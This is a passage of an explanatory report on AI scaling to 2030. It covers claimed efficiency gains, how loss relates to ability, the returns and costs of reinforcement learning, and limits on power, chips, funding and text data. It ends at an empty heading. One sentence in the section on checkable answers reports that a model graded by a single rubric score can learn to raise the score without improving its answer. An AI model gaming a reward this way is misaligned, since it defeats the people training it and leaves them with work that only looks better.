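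- Magic also cites gains over the Chinese model Kimi K2 of 2.5 times for its successor, Kimi K3, and 3.3 times for Meta's Muse Spark, but doesn't explain where these two figures come from.
- Suleyman told employees that Microsoft's new model used a quarter of the compute of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, and that it was 12 times as efficient as a DeepSeek model he did not specify.

All of these come from companies with a commercial interest in the results, and Magic's figure depends heavily on the text used to measure it. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, the saving is 21-fold on mathematics papers, 48-fold on private code and 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Kimi K3 wrote those solutions, so the last test partly measures how well a model predicts Kimi K3's writing. Magic also reports a 505-fold gain over its own recipe of late 2024, but that recipe was poor, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's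 was already 5.6 times as efficient.

Outsiders can at least roughly estimate the compute behind the published loss of Microsoft's model. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that the company trained it on 16,000 Nvidia chips for 38 days. If each chip averaged 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is plausible, the run took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suleyman's ratio would then put GPT-5.6 Sol's base model at about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both estimates could easily be off by a factor of two or more. Still, they suggest that developers got well below GPT-4's loss without a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, probably in large part because of better methods.

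The computer scientist Sara Hooker draws a stronger conclusion from this kind of progress in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She argues that the relation between training compute and performance has become uncertain and is changing quickly, and she points to small recent models that beat much larger old ones. This is a good objection to any forecast that uses compute as a stand-in for ability, but a weaker one to the scaling law, which compares models trained by the same method. Better methods and more compute also complement each other. After Magic had matched DeepSeek's model, it increased the compute tenfold and got a better model. Finding better methods also takes compute, since companies run large numbers of experiments to find them.

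### From lower loss to greater ability

Pachocki calls the new skills of his company's models "emergent." Researchers use the word for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, often with an abrupt rise in between. If abilities do arrive this way, researchers can't predict them from a smooth loss curve.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argues that the abruptness often comes from the scoring. If a task counts as solved only when the model gets 20 tokens in a row right, a model with 90% reliability per token succeeds 12% of the time. At 95% reliability it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Gradual improvement in the underlying skill therefore produces a sharp rise in the score. Magic prefers loss to test scores partly for this reason.

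The argument explains some of what was puzzling but does not make forecasts much easier. To predict when a model will be able to do a job, a forecaster would have to know how many steps the job has and how reliable each one must be, and that information is rarely available for real jobs. Averaging the loss over tokens also hides the tokens that matter. In a proof of 1,000 tokens, one decisive token to which the model gave a probability of 1% adds less than 0.005 to the loss, even if getting it wrong ruins the proof. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers similarly say that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

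In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how well loss predicts scores on 66 tasks. The standard method assumes that as average loss falls, accuracy rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve from near the level of guessing and flattens near a maximum. They gave this method an advantage by supplying each model's true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to estimate. Its accuracy predictions were still off by 3.6 percentage points on average, and the error was about four times as large on models of unfamiliar size and design as on familiar ones. No single curve could fit all the tasks, because some improved with scale, some stalled and a few got worse.

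Their own method is a small neural network that takes as input the model's accuracy over the first fifth of training and the loss on each separate token. It cut the average error to 2 points. A version that used no losses and only extended the earlier scores beat the logistic curve on nine of ten standard benchmarks. Adding the average loss made its predictions worse on eight of the ten. This suggests that the average loss contains less information about particular abilities than earlier scores on those abilities do. The result may not carry over to the largest models, since the models in these experiments had at most 12 billion parameters, and most had 1 billion or fewer.

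On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150, a rise of about 24 points over a period in which the loss of OpenAI's base models hardly changed. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. The gain since GPT-5 is about 16 points a year, close to the 15 points a year that Epoch AI found for the period after April 2024. So measured ability has risen at nearly the same pace whether the loss was flat or falling steeply.

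There are at least two possible explanations. Later training may have supplied most of the gains until 2025, with pretraining supplying some of them in 2026 just as gains from later training became harder to get. Or the index may be too coarse to measure what changed. Solving an open problem in mathematics is a large advance for mathematicians, but it may barely change a model's average score over dozens of standard tests. Pachocki's account favours the second explanation, because he reports that the mathematical breakthroughs began once OpenAI upgraded to the model with a loss of 0.76. Mowshowitz accepts the report but questions the inference. Everything about these models was improving at once, and a correlation over a single series of models cannot isolate the effect of the loss.

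A constant rise of 15 points a year in the index is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ. An IQ increase from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100, because the spacing comes from the statistical model behind the scores. People also choose and design benchmarks with current AI models in mind. The index and the length of task that models can complete both began to rise faster in 2024, and many forecasters treat each as confirmation of the other. The post points out that a shared fault in measurement could produce both accelerations.

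### The dispute over whether scaling is enough

The best-known defenders of scaling run companies that depend on it. Sam Altman told an audience at Stanford that betting against the scaling of large language models now seems "quite misguided," and that a generation of researchers had held the field back by being too sure of what scaling could not do. His main evidence, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, is that an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing mathematical conjecture, which showed that such models can produce new knowledge. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said similar things.

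Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who now has his own company, AMI Labs, argues that scaling language models will never lead to human-level AI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains his reasoning, which is that people need far less experience to learn than AI systems do. A learner in Florida can take a driving test after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles and still makes odd mistakes. (Waymo's system isn't a language model, but language models also need a huge number of examples.) LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, compresses what it observes into a more abstract form, without the irrelevant detail, and makes its predictions in that form instead of predicting every word or pixel. He would combine this with a second system that learns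 from the results of its own actions. In one test, a robot using a version of the first system moved objects it had never seen.

Sutskever's position is milder. He divides recent history into an age of research up to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and thinks the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers." On this view, compute is still necessary, but multiplying it is no longer a sufficient strategy.

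The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that the field needs new architectures because scaling would not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do nearly any mental work a person can. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he cites Altman's remark that there is probably another architecture to find, which would improve on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. The title overstates this remark, since a better architecture could exist even if the present one continues to improve with scale. Marcus also cites Elon Musk's admission that xAI "was not built right" and a delay to a Meta model, but both could reflect how those companies were managed.

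Much of this argument is about two different claims, that more compute will keep lowering the loss and that a lower loss, even with further training, will let models do everything people can. LeCun and Sutskever doubt the second but needn't deny the first, and *Scaling works* concedes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working. Altman's example from mathematics counters the crudest version of their doubt, that language models can only repeat what they have read, but not LeCun's point about learning from few examples. Where examples are plentiful, as in programming, needing millions of them only makes a model expensive to train. The weakness matters more in work that leaves few records or where it takes months to learn whether a decision was right. Altman himself told the Stanford audience that on very long tasks requiring a lot of judgement, language models "seem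 much worse than people."

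## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The loss of OpenAI's base models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so most of the gain in ability over that period probably came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and from longer reasoning.

### One training step

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical training step. The model attempts each of 48 mathematics problems 16 times, writing up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 of solution per attempt. A program checks only the final answer against the known one and gives the attempt a reward of +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

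The training procedure then compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is −0.5, so each right attempt is 1.5 above average and each wrong one is 0.5 below. The procedure adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less so, then moves on to another 48 problems.

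If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and these run out as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they permanently dropped any problem the model solved at least 90% of the time.

Each reinforcement learning step also provides little information for the compute it uses. The model receives a single reward for an attempt of up to 14,000 tokens, whereas in pretraining it is corrected on every token. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

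### Longer reasoning in use

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. A reasoning model breaks a competition problem into steps, detects some of its own mistakes, tries another approach when one fails, and then writes a short answer.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad. With one attempt per problem, the older GPT-4o solved 9%, and o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, solved 74%. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score only to 13% and o1's to 83%. Choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised o1's score to 93%.

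In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, Levi (2026) derives a similar pattern in a much simpler mathematical model. If a perfect checker recognises right answers, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls as a power law in k. Training makes the power law steeper, up to a limit set by the hardest problems. With an exponent of 0.25, a hundred times as many attempts cut the unsolved share about threefold, and with 0.5 they cut it tenfold. It is therefore more efficient to train until the power law stops getting steeper before adding more attempts.

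OpenAI also published two plots of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line in each plot, with compute on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of compute added about the same number of percentage points. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes.

### A curve with a ceiling

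An accuracy score cannot rise past 100%, so those lines have to bend somewhere. Khatri and colleagues, a team from Meta and several universities, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying where. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour.) Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, and the longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. They regularly tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of training and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

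R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of training compute, and R₀ is the share at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the success rate that the run approaches but never passes.
- C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

A power law fitted to the first half of the longest run predicted that the model would eventually succeed every time, but the run levelled off near 65%, close to the S-curve's prediction of 64.5%. The power law was also unstable, since leaving out some of the earliest points changed its prediction from 100% to 74%.

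The S-curve and the Chinchilla formula are similar. Both have a limit, the ceiling A for the S-curve and the floor E for Chinchilla, and well beyond C_mid the S-curve approaches A as a power law. In practice, the limit matters sooner in reinforcement learning, where a single run can come close to the ceiling. No pretraining experiment has come close enough to the floor to measure it.

A ceiling makes early results misleading. If B is 2, about what Khatri and colleagues measured for their best recipe, a run has made 20% of its possible gain at half of C_mid, 50% at C_mid and 80% at twice C_mid. On a logarithmic chart, these three points lie on a straight line, rising 30 percentage points with each doubling of compute. At the next doubling, the line gives an impossible 110%, while the curve gives 94%. The doubling after that adds only about 4 points. A forecaster who fits a curve with a ceiling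 still needs a long run to locate the ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used a straight line instead because it had too little compute to locate the ceiling.

The ceiling also depends on the recipe. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 just by computing the model's last layer more precisely. Longer reasoning, larger batches of problems and a larger model also raised it. So a curve fitted to one run can predict how that run will end, but it is little help in predicting the results of a different recipe. Even the successful prediction extended only to twice the compute used in the fit, on problems like those in training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the reliability of such forecasts varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

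Researchers also disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more consistently. Cheng and colleagues usually saw the second pattern, especially in mathematics. After training, a model solved more problems on the first attempt than its base model did, but fewer within 1,024 attempts. It also used an average of 2.7 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.2. But on a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 4% to 10% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, though 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model would never have found it.

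### Ord's estimate of the returns

Ord estimated the returns to reinforcement learning from the slopes of OpenAI's two plots for o1. Using 100 times as much compute for answering raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, whereas using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning instead of 100 times as much compute for answering. OpenAI's chart for the next model, o3, fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold.

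Companies could at first scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute, because they were using so little for it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases total training compute by about 9%. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in July 2025. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5.

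Ord also estimates that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which nobody could afford. This estimate is the weakest part of his case because it combines the slopes from the o1 plots with two older estimates of how training compute trades off against inference compute, one of them from board games.

Ord also argues that the gains of reasoning models come mostly from reasoning for longer. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an earlier model that Ord assumes was its base. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model scored 6 points higher when both wrote the same number of tokens. Reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on graduate-level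 science questions and 92% on a mock AIME.

These percentages understate the contribution of training, because the earlier model had not learned to use 30 times as many tokens well. The 28 points required both the training and the longer reasoning. Ord's point about cost still holds, since an answer 30 times as long costs about 30 times as much every time.

### Paying once or paying on every task

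By Ord's estimate, ten times as much reinforcement learning brings about the same improvement as three times as much reasoning. Which is cheaper depends on how many tasks the model will do. Suppose that pretraining cost $500 million and that a task costs $0.10 to run, so tripling the reasoning adds $0.20 to every task. (These prices are invented.)

| | Reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining cost | It starts equal to pretraining cost |
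|---|---|---|
| Cost of ten times as much | $45 million | $4.5 billion |
| Number of tasks at which both options cost the same | 225 million | 22.5 billion |
| Training cost per task, spread over 10 billion tasks | $0.0045 | $0.45 |

Over 10 billion tasks, extra training costs far less than longer reasoning in the first case and more than twice as much in the second. As spending on reinforcement learning grows, developers therefore have more reason to choose longer reasoning, which moves the cost from a single training budget to every use of the model. Users can limit that cost by using long reasoning only for hard tasks.

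Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that the gains come largely with longer outputs but disputes that they stay expensive. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5 to 10 times a year, as smaller models learn to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, models learn to reason more concisely, and chips do more work per dollar. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, which is still about fivefold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $2,000 two years later, or $500 if costs fell tenfold a year.

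Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because it comes from a few points on a chart without numbers on its compute axis. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe's curve was more than twice as steep as a standard method's. If OpenAI's methods have improved as much since o1, Ord's 10,000-fold increase shrinks to a hundredfold. This objection is serious, although the study used far less compute than o1 and o3, and even its best curve levels off.

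The objection about cost is less decisive, because falling prices mainly help people who can wait. A firm that adopts a proven ability two years late pays the lower price, but an AI company that wants the newest ability for its own research pays the launch price for each new model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given test score has fallen very fast, but that much of the progress in top scores was possible only with more costly models. Epoch AI itself warns that small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so prices for real work may be falling more slowly.

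A model may also cost more to run just because it is doing larger tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes measuring a model's cost as a share of what a person would charge for the same work. If a model does a $100 job for $5 and later a $1,000 job for $50, its cost has risen tenfold but its share is still 5%. If the larger job costs $500, the share has risen to 50%, and one more doubling would make the model as expensive as the person. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 resembled the first case, but its charts use made-up data to illustrate the idea.

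In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, Ord saw room for roughly two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning and predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+." The steady rise of the capabilities index during 2026 therefore doesn't contradict his prediction.

### The need for checkable answers

Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training because a program can mark the work at almost no cost, by comparing an answer with the known one or running the code against a set of tests. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues had 7,400 steps and needed at least five million answers marked, far more than the partners at a law firm could mark if the answers were legal memos.

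The benefit of repeated attempts at a task also depends on checking. OpenAI trained a version of o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, and had it choose 50 of its many programs to submit for each problem. It scored 213 points, compared with an estimated 156 if it had chosen at random. When it was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and the contest's own grader identified the good ones, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

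Many other tasks have no such grader, even setting aside the unclear goals of real work. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists three common features of valuable open-ended tasks: no program can judge overall quality, an answer has to meet several requirements at once, and many different answers are good. Developers' two main substitutes for a checker are a reward model, trained on human preferences to score answers, and a rubric, a list of criteria that another model uses to grade them.

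Tian and colleagues point out that once a model's answers all meet a rubric criterion, that criterion no longer separates better answers from worse ones, just as a model learns nothing from a mathematics problem when all 16 attempts are right. *Open Rubric System* (2026) adds that when a rubric is reduced to a single score, a model can learn to raise the score without improving the answer.

The benchmarks behind many forecasts consist largely of tasks that a program can grade, which are also the easiest to train on. Ord argues that benchmark scores have therefore become less representative of performance on other tasks since reasoning models arrived. There was an early hint of this in blind comparisons of o1-preview and GPT-4o. People strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing and language tasks.

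Experiments from 2026 show that gains carry over to other tasks, but unevenly. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied both the training questions and the source of the reward. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on either 5,000 mathematics problems with an answer checker or 5,000 chat requests with a reward model.

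| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics problems, answer checker | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on checkable problems also improved conversation, but only to about half the level reached with the reward model. More checkable questions didn't close the gap, as another model trained on 46 times as many reached only 30.3%. Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as training with the answer checker did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. So at least in a small model, some gains in reasoning don't require automatic checking. Yin and colleagues suggest that human preferences may contain some information about which answers are correct.

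The conversation scores are also less reliable than the mathematics scores, because they measure how often another AI model preferred an answer to a competing one, and the preferred answer can still be bad advice.

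## Whether compute and data can keep growing

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to the November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. By comparison, mobile phone adoption doubled each year at its fastest, in the 1980s.

The most recent part of this trend is poorly documented. In the first half of 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, 28 months after GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the record grew about fourfold a year between them. Companies rarely publish such figures, so larger runs may have happened since, but outsiders can't confirm that fivefold annual growth has continued.

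### More chips, better chips and longer runs

A training run's compute is the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run. Epoch AI estimates that for large models since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of the chips 1.41-fold. Together these imply that compute grew about 3.6-fold a year, compared with 4.2-fold when measured directly. The two figures differ because developers disclose different details for different models.

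Longer training runs will probably stop adding to compute growth soon, because a long run commits a developer to the chips and methods available when it began. If better chips and methods together multiply what an hour of training achieves by e^g each year, a run of T years that must end on a fixed date achieves an amount proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. That makes g about 1.4 and the best length 8.6 months. Runs have been lengthening about 1.4-fold a year and should reach this limit around May 2027, although the margin of error extends from 2025 to 2029. After that, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster.

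Chip supply is growing more slowly. The AI chips sold each quarter provide about 2.5 times as much computing power as those sold a year earlier. If the largest run grows fivefold a year while capacity grows 2.5-fold and run length stays the same, the run needs twice the share of the world's AI chips each year. That share has some room to grow, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. But a company that started with a tenth of the world's capacity would need all of it after little more than three years.

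### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined how large a training run could be by the end of the decade if developers were willing to pay for it. It considered four limits separately.

| Limit | Largest possible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites in the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
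| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and about what fourfold annual growth would produce. Reaching it by mid-2030 would require the largest run's compute to grow a little over threefold a year from Grok 4's level, so the forecast can come true even if the fivefold trend ends.

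**Power.** The estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts in all. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, so power demand would grow only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts (GW). That is more than all the data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest hub in the US, could draw in 2024.

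Later estimates are similar or higher. Epoch AI's summary of its joint paper with EPRI, the power industry's research institute, gives a forecast of 4–16 GW for the largest training runs of 2030. An Epoch AI paper from April 2025, described in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW, 2 million chips and $200 billion. According to the paper, companies could probably find the chips and the money, but no industrial site had ever drawn that much power.

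By late 2026, the largest AI data centres were approaching 1 GW of power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a single site would reach 6 GW in early 2029. Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre, or a gas or solar plant, in about two years, but expanding the grid takes longer. In the US, Epoch AI found in 2024 that new transmission lines took about ten years, connecting a new power plant about five, and delivery of a transformer up to two. More money doesn't shorten these waits much, so companies have tried to put data centres next to power plants.

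The price of electricity matters less than its availability. Epoch AI estimated that building and fueling new gas plants with carbon capture would add only about 20% to what a developer spends on chips. This could rise to 40% by 2030, because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more energy-efficient.

**Chips.** Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same computing power. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million. The world would have to produce about 100 million, because other companies also want chips and developers need many of theirs to serve customers.

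Epoch AI's main concerns were two late steps in chip production. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, has to package each processor together with stacks of fast memory, and the packaging plants take time to equip. The memory comes from a few suppliers, which had sold nearly all their output up to 2026. Epoch AI projected that each year the number of AI chips would grow by 30–100% and the speed of each chip by 44%, so total computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. The measured 2.5-fold growth is in the upper half of that range, so neither step has limited production more than Epoch AI expected.

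Memory has nevertheless become the main component cost of AI chips, accounting for nearly two-thirds of the total by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Scarcity could explain this, but so could designs that put more memory on each chip. The total computing power shipped can still jump when a new design arrives. Broadcom's shipments of the TPU, Google's own AI chip, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, while the number of chips rose only about 65%.

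The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If it ran at 40% of its theoretical maximum speed with 8-bit numbers, it could do about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in five months, roughly 30 times the compute used to train Grok 4. But its owner, SpaceXAI, shares the site with other companies, and few developers would give one training run so many chips for so long.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, one site would reach 20 million in early 2029. Current plans imply slower growth. The largest planned site, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million by January 2028, when the trend would put the largest site at about 6 million. At the slower pace, a single site would reach 20 million in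 the spring of 2030. New projects could still close the gap, and developers can also link several sites for one run.

Adding chips can't eliminate latency in training, because some computations have to wait for others. A model's layers run one after another, and the model must finish each batch of training text before it starts the next. Larger batches reduce the number of training steps, but beyond a certain size, making them even larger barely reduces it further.

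The distance between data centres adds little delay to a training run. If data centres all over the US shared a run on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, each model update would take about 0.11 seconds to travel between them. A 300-day run would have time for 240 million updates, and at 60 million tokens per batch the model could process about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens. By the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times the 2030 target.

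*Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) gives a more pessimistic estimate. It puts the final latency wall at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP but finds that moving data between chips starts to limit scaling at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which it projected developers would reach around late 2027. The paper suggests increasing batch sizes aggressively, but it is uncertain whether that would work at this scale because Epoch AI could only speculate about how the largest useful batch grows with the model.

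### What revenue would justify the spending

Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year. On that trend, the successor to a training run that costs $1 billion in 2026 would cost $150 billion in 2030. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that their combined capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they would have to fund any further increase from savings, borrowing or new investors. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking had doubled to 1.4% of US output by early 2026.

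The revenue needed to justify this investment depends mostly on how long the equipment stays useful. Epoch AI estimates that a 1.1 GW site in Indiana with about 700,000 H100-equivalents has a capital cost of $35 billion. The table compares this site with the $200 billion system projected for 2030. The table assumes that investors want a 10% annual return, the site runs at full power, electricity costs 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the AI company using the site spends half its revenue on compute.

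| Useful life of the equipment | Yearly revenue needed for the $35 billion site | Yearly revenue needed for the $200 billion system |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $30 billion | $175 billion |
| 5 years | $20 billion | $120 billion |
| 8 years | $15 billion | $90 billion |

Under the same half-of-revenue rule, Anthropic would need revenue of about $80 billion a year to support its compute spending of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Each company's revenue would have to grow as fast to keep the ratio constant.

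About 1.4% of US output is $430 billion a year. If investment stayed at that level and the equipment lasted five years, its owners would eventually need about $570 billion a year to recover the cost with a 10% return, before paying for electricity. If AI companies rented all of it and spent half their revenue on compute, they would need about $1.1 trillion in annual revenue. The amount needed is probably lower, since some of this hardware improves advertising or search, where existing businesses can cover its cost without separate AI revenue.

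Epoch AI points out that employers worldwide pay about $60 trillion a year for labour, so $1.1 trillion is less than 2% of the wage bill. Investors can justify the spending if they expect AI to replace even a small part of that work, but not if they expect only a useful office tool. An August 2026 Epoch AI case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

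The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace of compute growth beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, compute would grow only as chips became cheaper, and repeating this decade's increase would take until about 2050. That date is consistent with the trend in chip performance per dollar, which has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, another 10,000-fold increase would take 23 years.

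### Votes on data centres

Investors can change their minds much faster than builders can. On 5 November 2026, in the week of the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq fell 5% by early afternoon and the broader S&P 500 fell 3.7%, CBS News reported in *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks*. Nvidia lost 7.5%, its competitor AMD 14.6%, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, 12.1%. Investors feared that the Democrats' sweeping victories would strengthen the widespread public opposition to data centres and slow their construction.

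Falling share prices don't stop construction already under way, but they can make funding more expensive for companies that rely on outside money. So far, construction plans have changed less than share prices. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that Senator Bernie Sanders and newly elected Democrats called for a national moratorium on data centres, while the utility Duke Energy kept its $103 billion investment plan and the Texas grid company Oncor planned to spend 20% more. Because a large site takes about two years to build, a ban on new projects in 2027 would mainly reduce the capacity available from 2029.

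### How much text is left

Under the Chinchilla formula, the best amount of training data grows with the square root of compute, so fourfold annual growth in compute requires twice as much text each year. But Epoch AI expects the stock of text on the web to grow by only about 50% between 2024 and 2030.

One study estimated that the web pages indexed by search engines contain 500 trillion tokens once duplicates are removed. Its range ran from 100 trillion, for collections already compiled, to 3,000 trillion if private text is included. The study builds on an earlier attempt by Villalobos and colleagues to measure the total stock of human-written text. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, a thirtieth of the central estimate. If training sets doubled every year, they would use up the indexed web in about five years, around 2029. If compute grew fivefold a year,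 this would happen by late 2028.

At 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters, which would take about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run at the 2030 target of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need roughly 820 trillion tokens, so text alone would fall short, though not by much.

Filtering for quality makes the shortage more serious. FineWeb, a public training set, contains only about 15% of the tokens collected for it. If developers filtered the whole indexed web as strictly, 75 trillion tokens would remain. That is only five times the largest known training set of 2024, and training sets that doubled in size each year would exhaust it by the end of 2026. Developers also commonly train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which uses up text sooner.

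Images and video could add to the supply of training data. Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens, they would add roughly 400 trillion tokens. But published methods for encoding images use anywhere from 2 to 290 tokens per image, and it is unclear how much a model learns about law or chemistry from video. Because of these uncertainties, Epoch AI's range for data is much wider than its range for any other limit.

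### Training on the same text again

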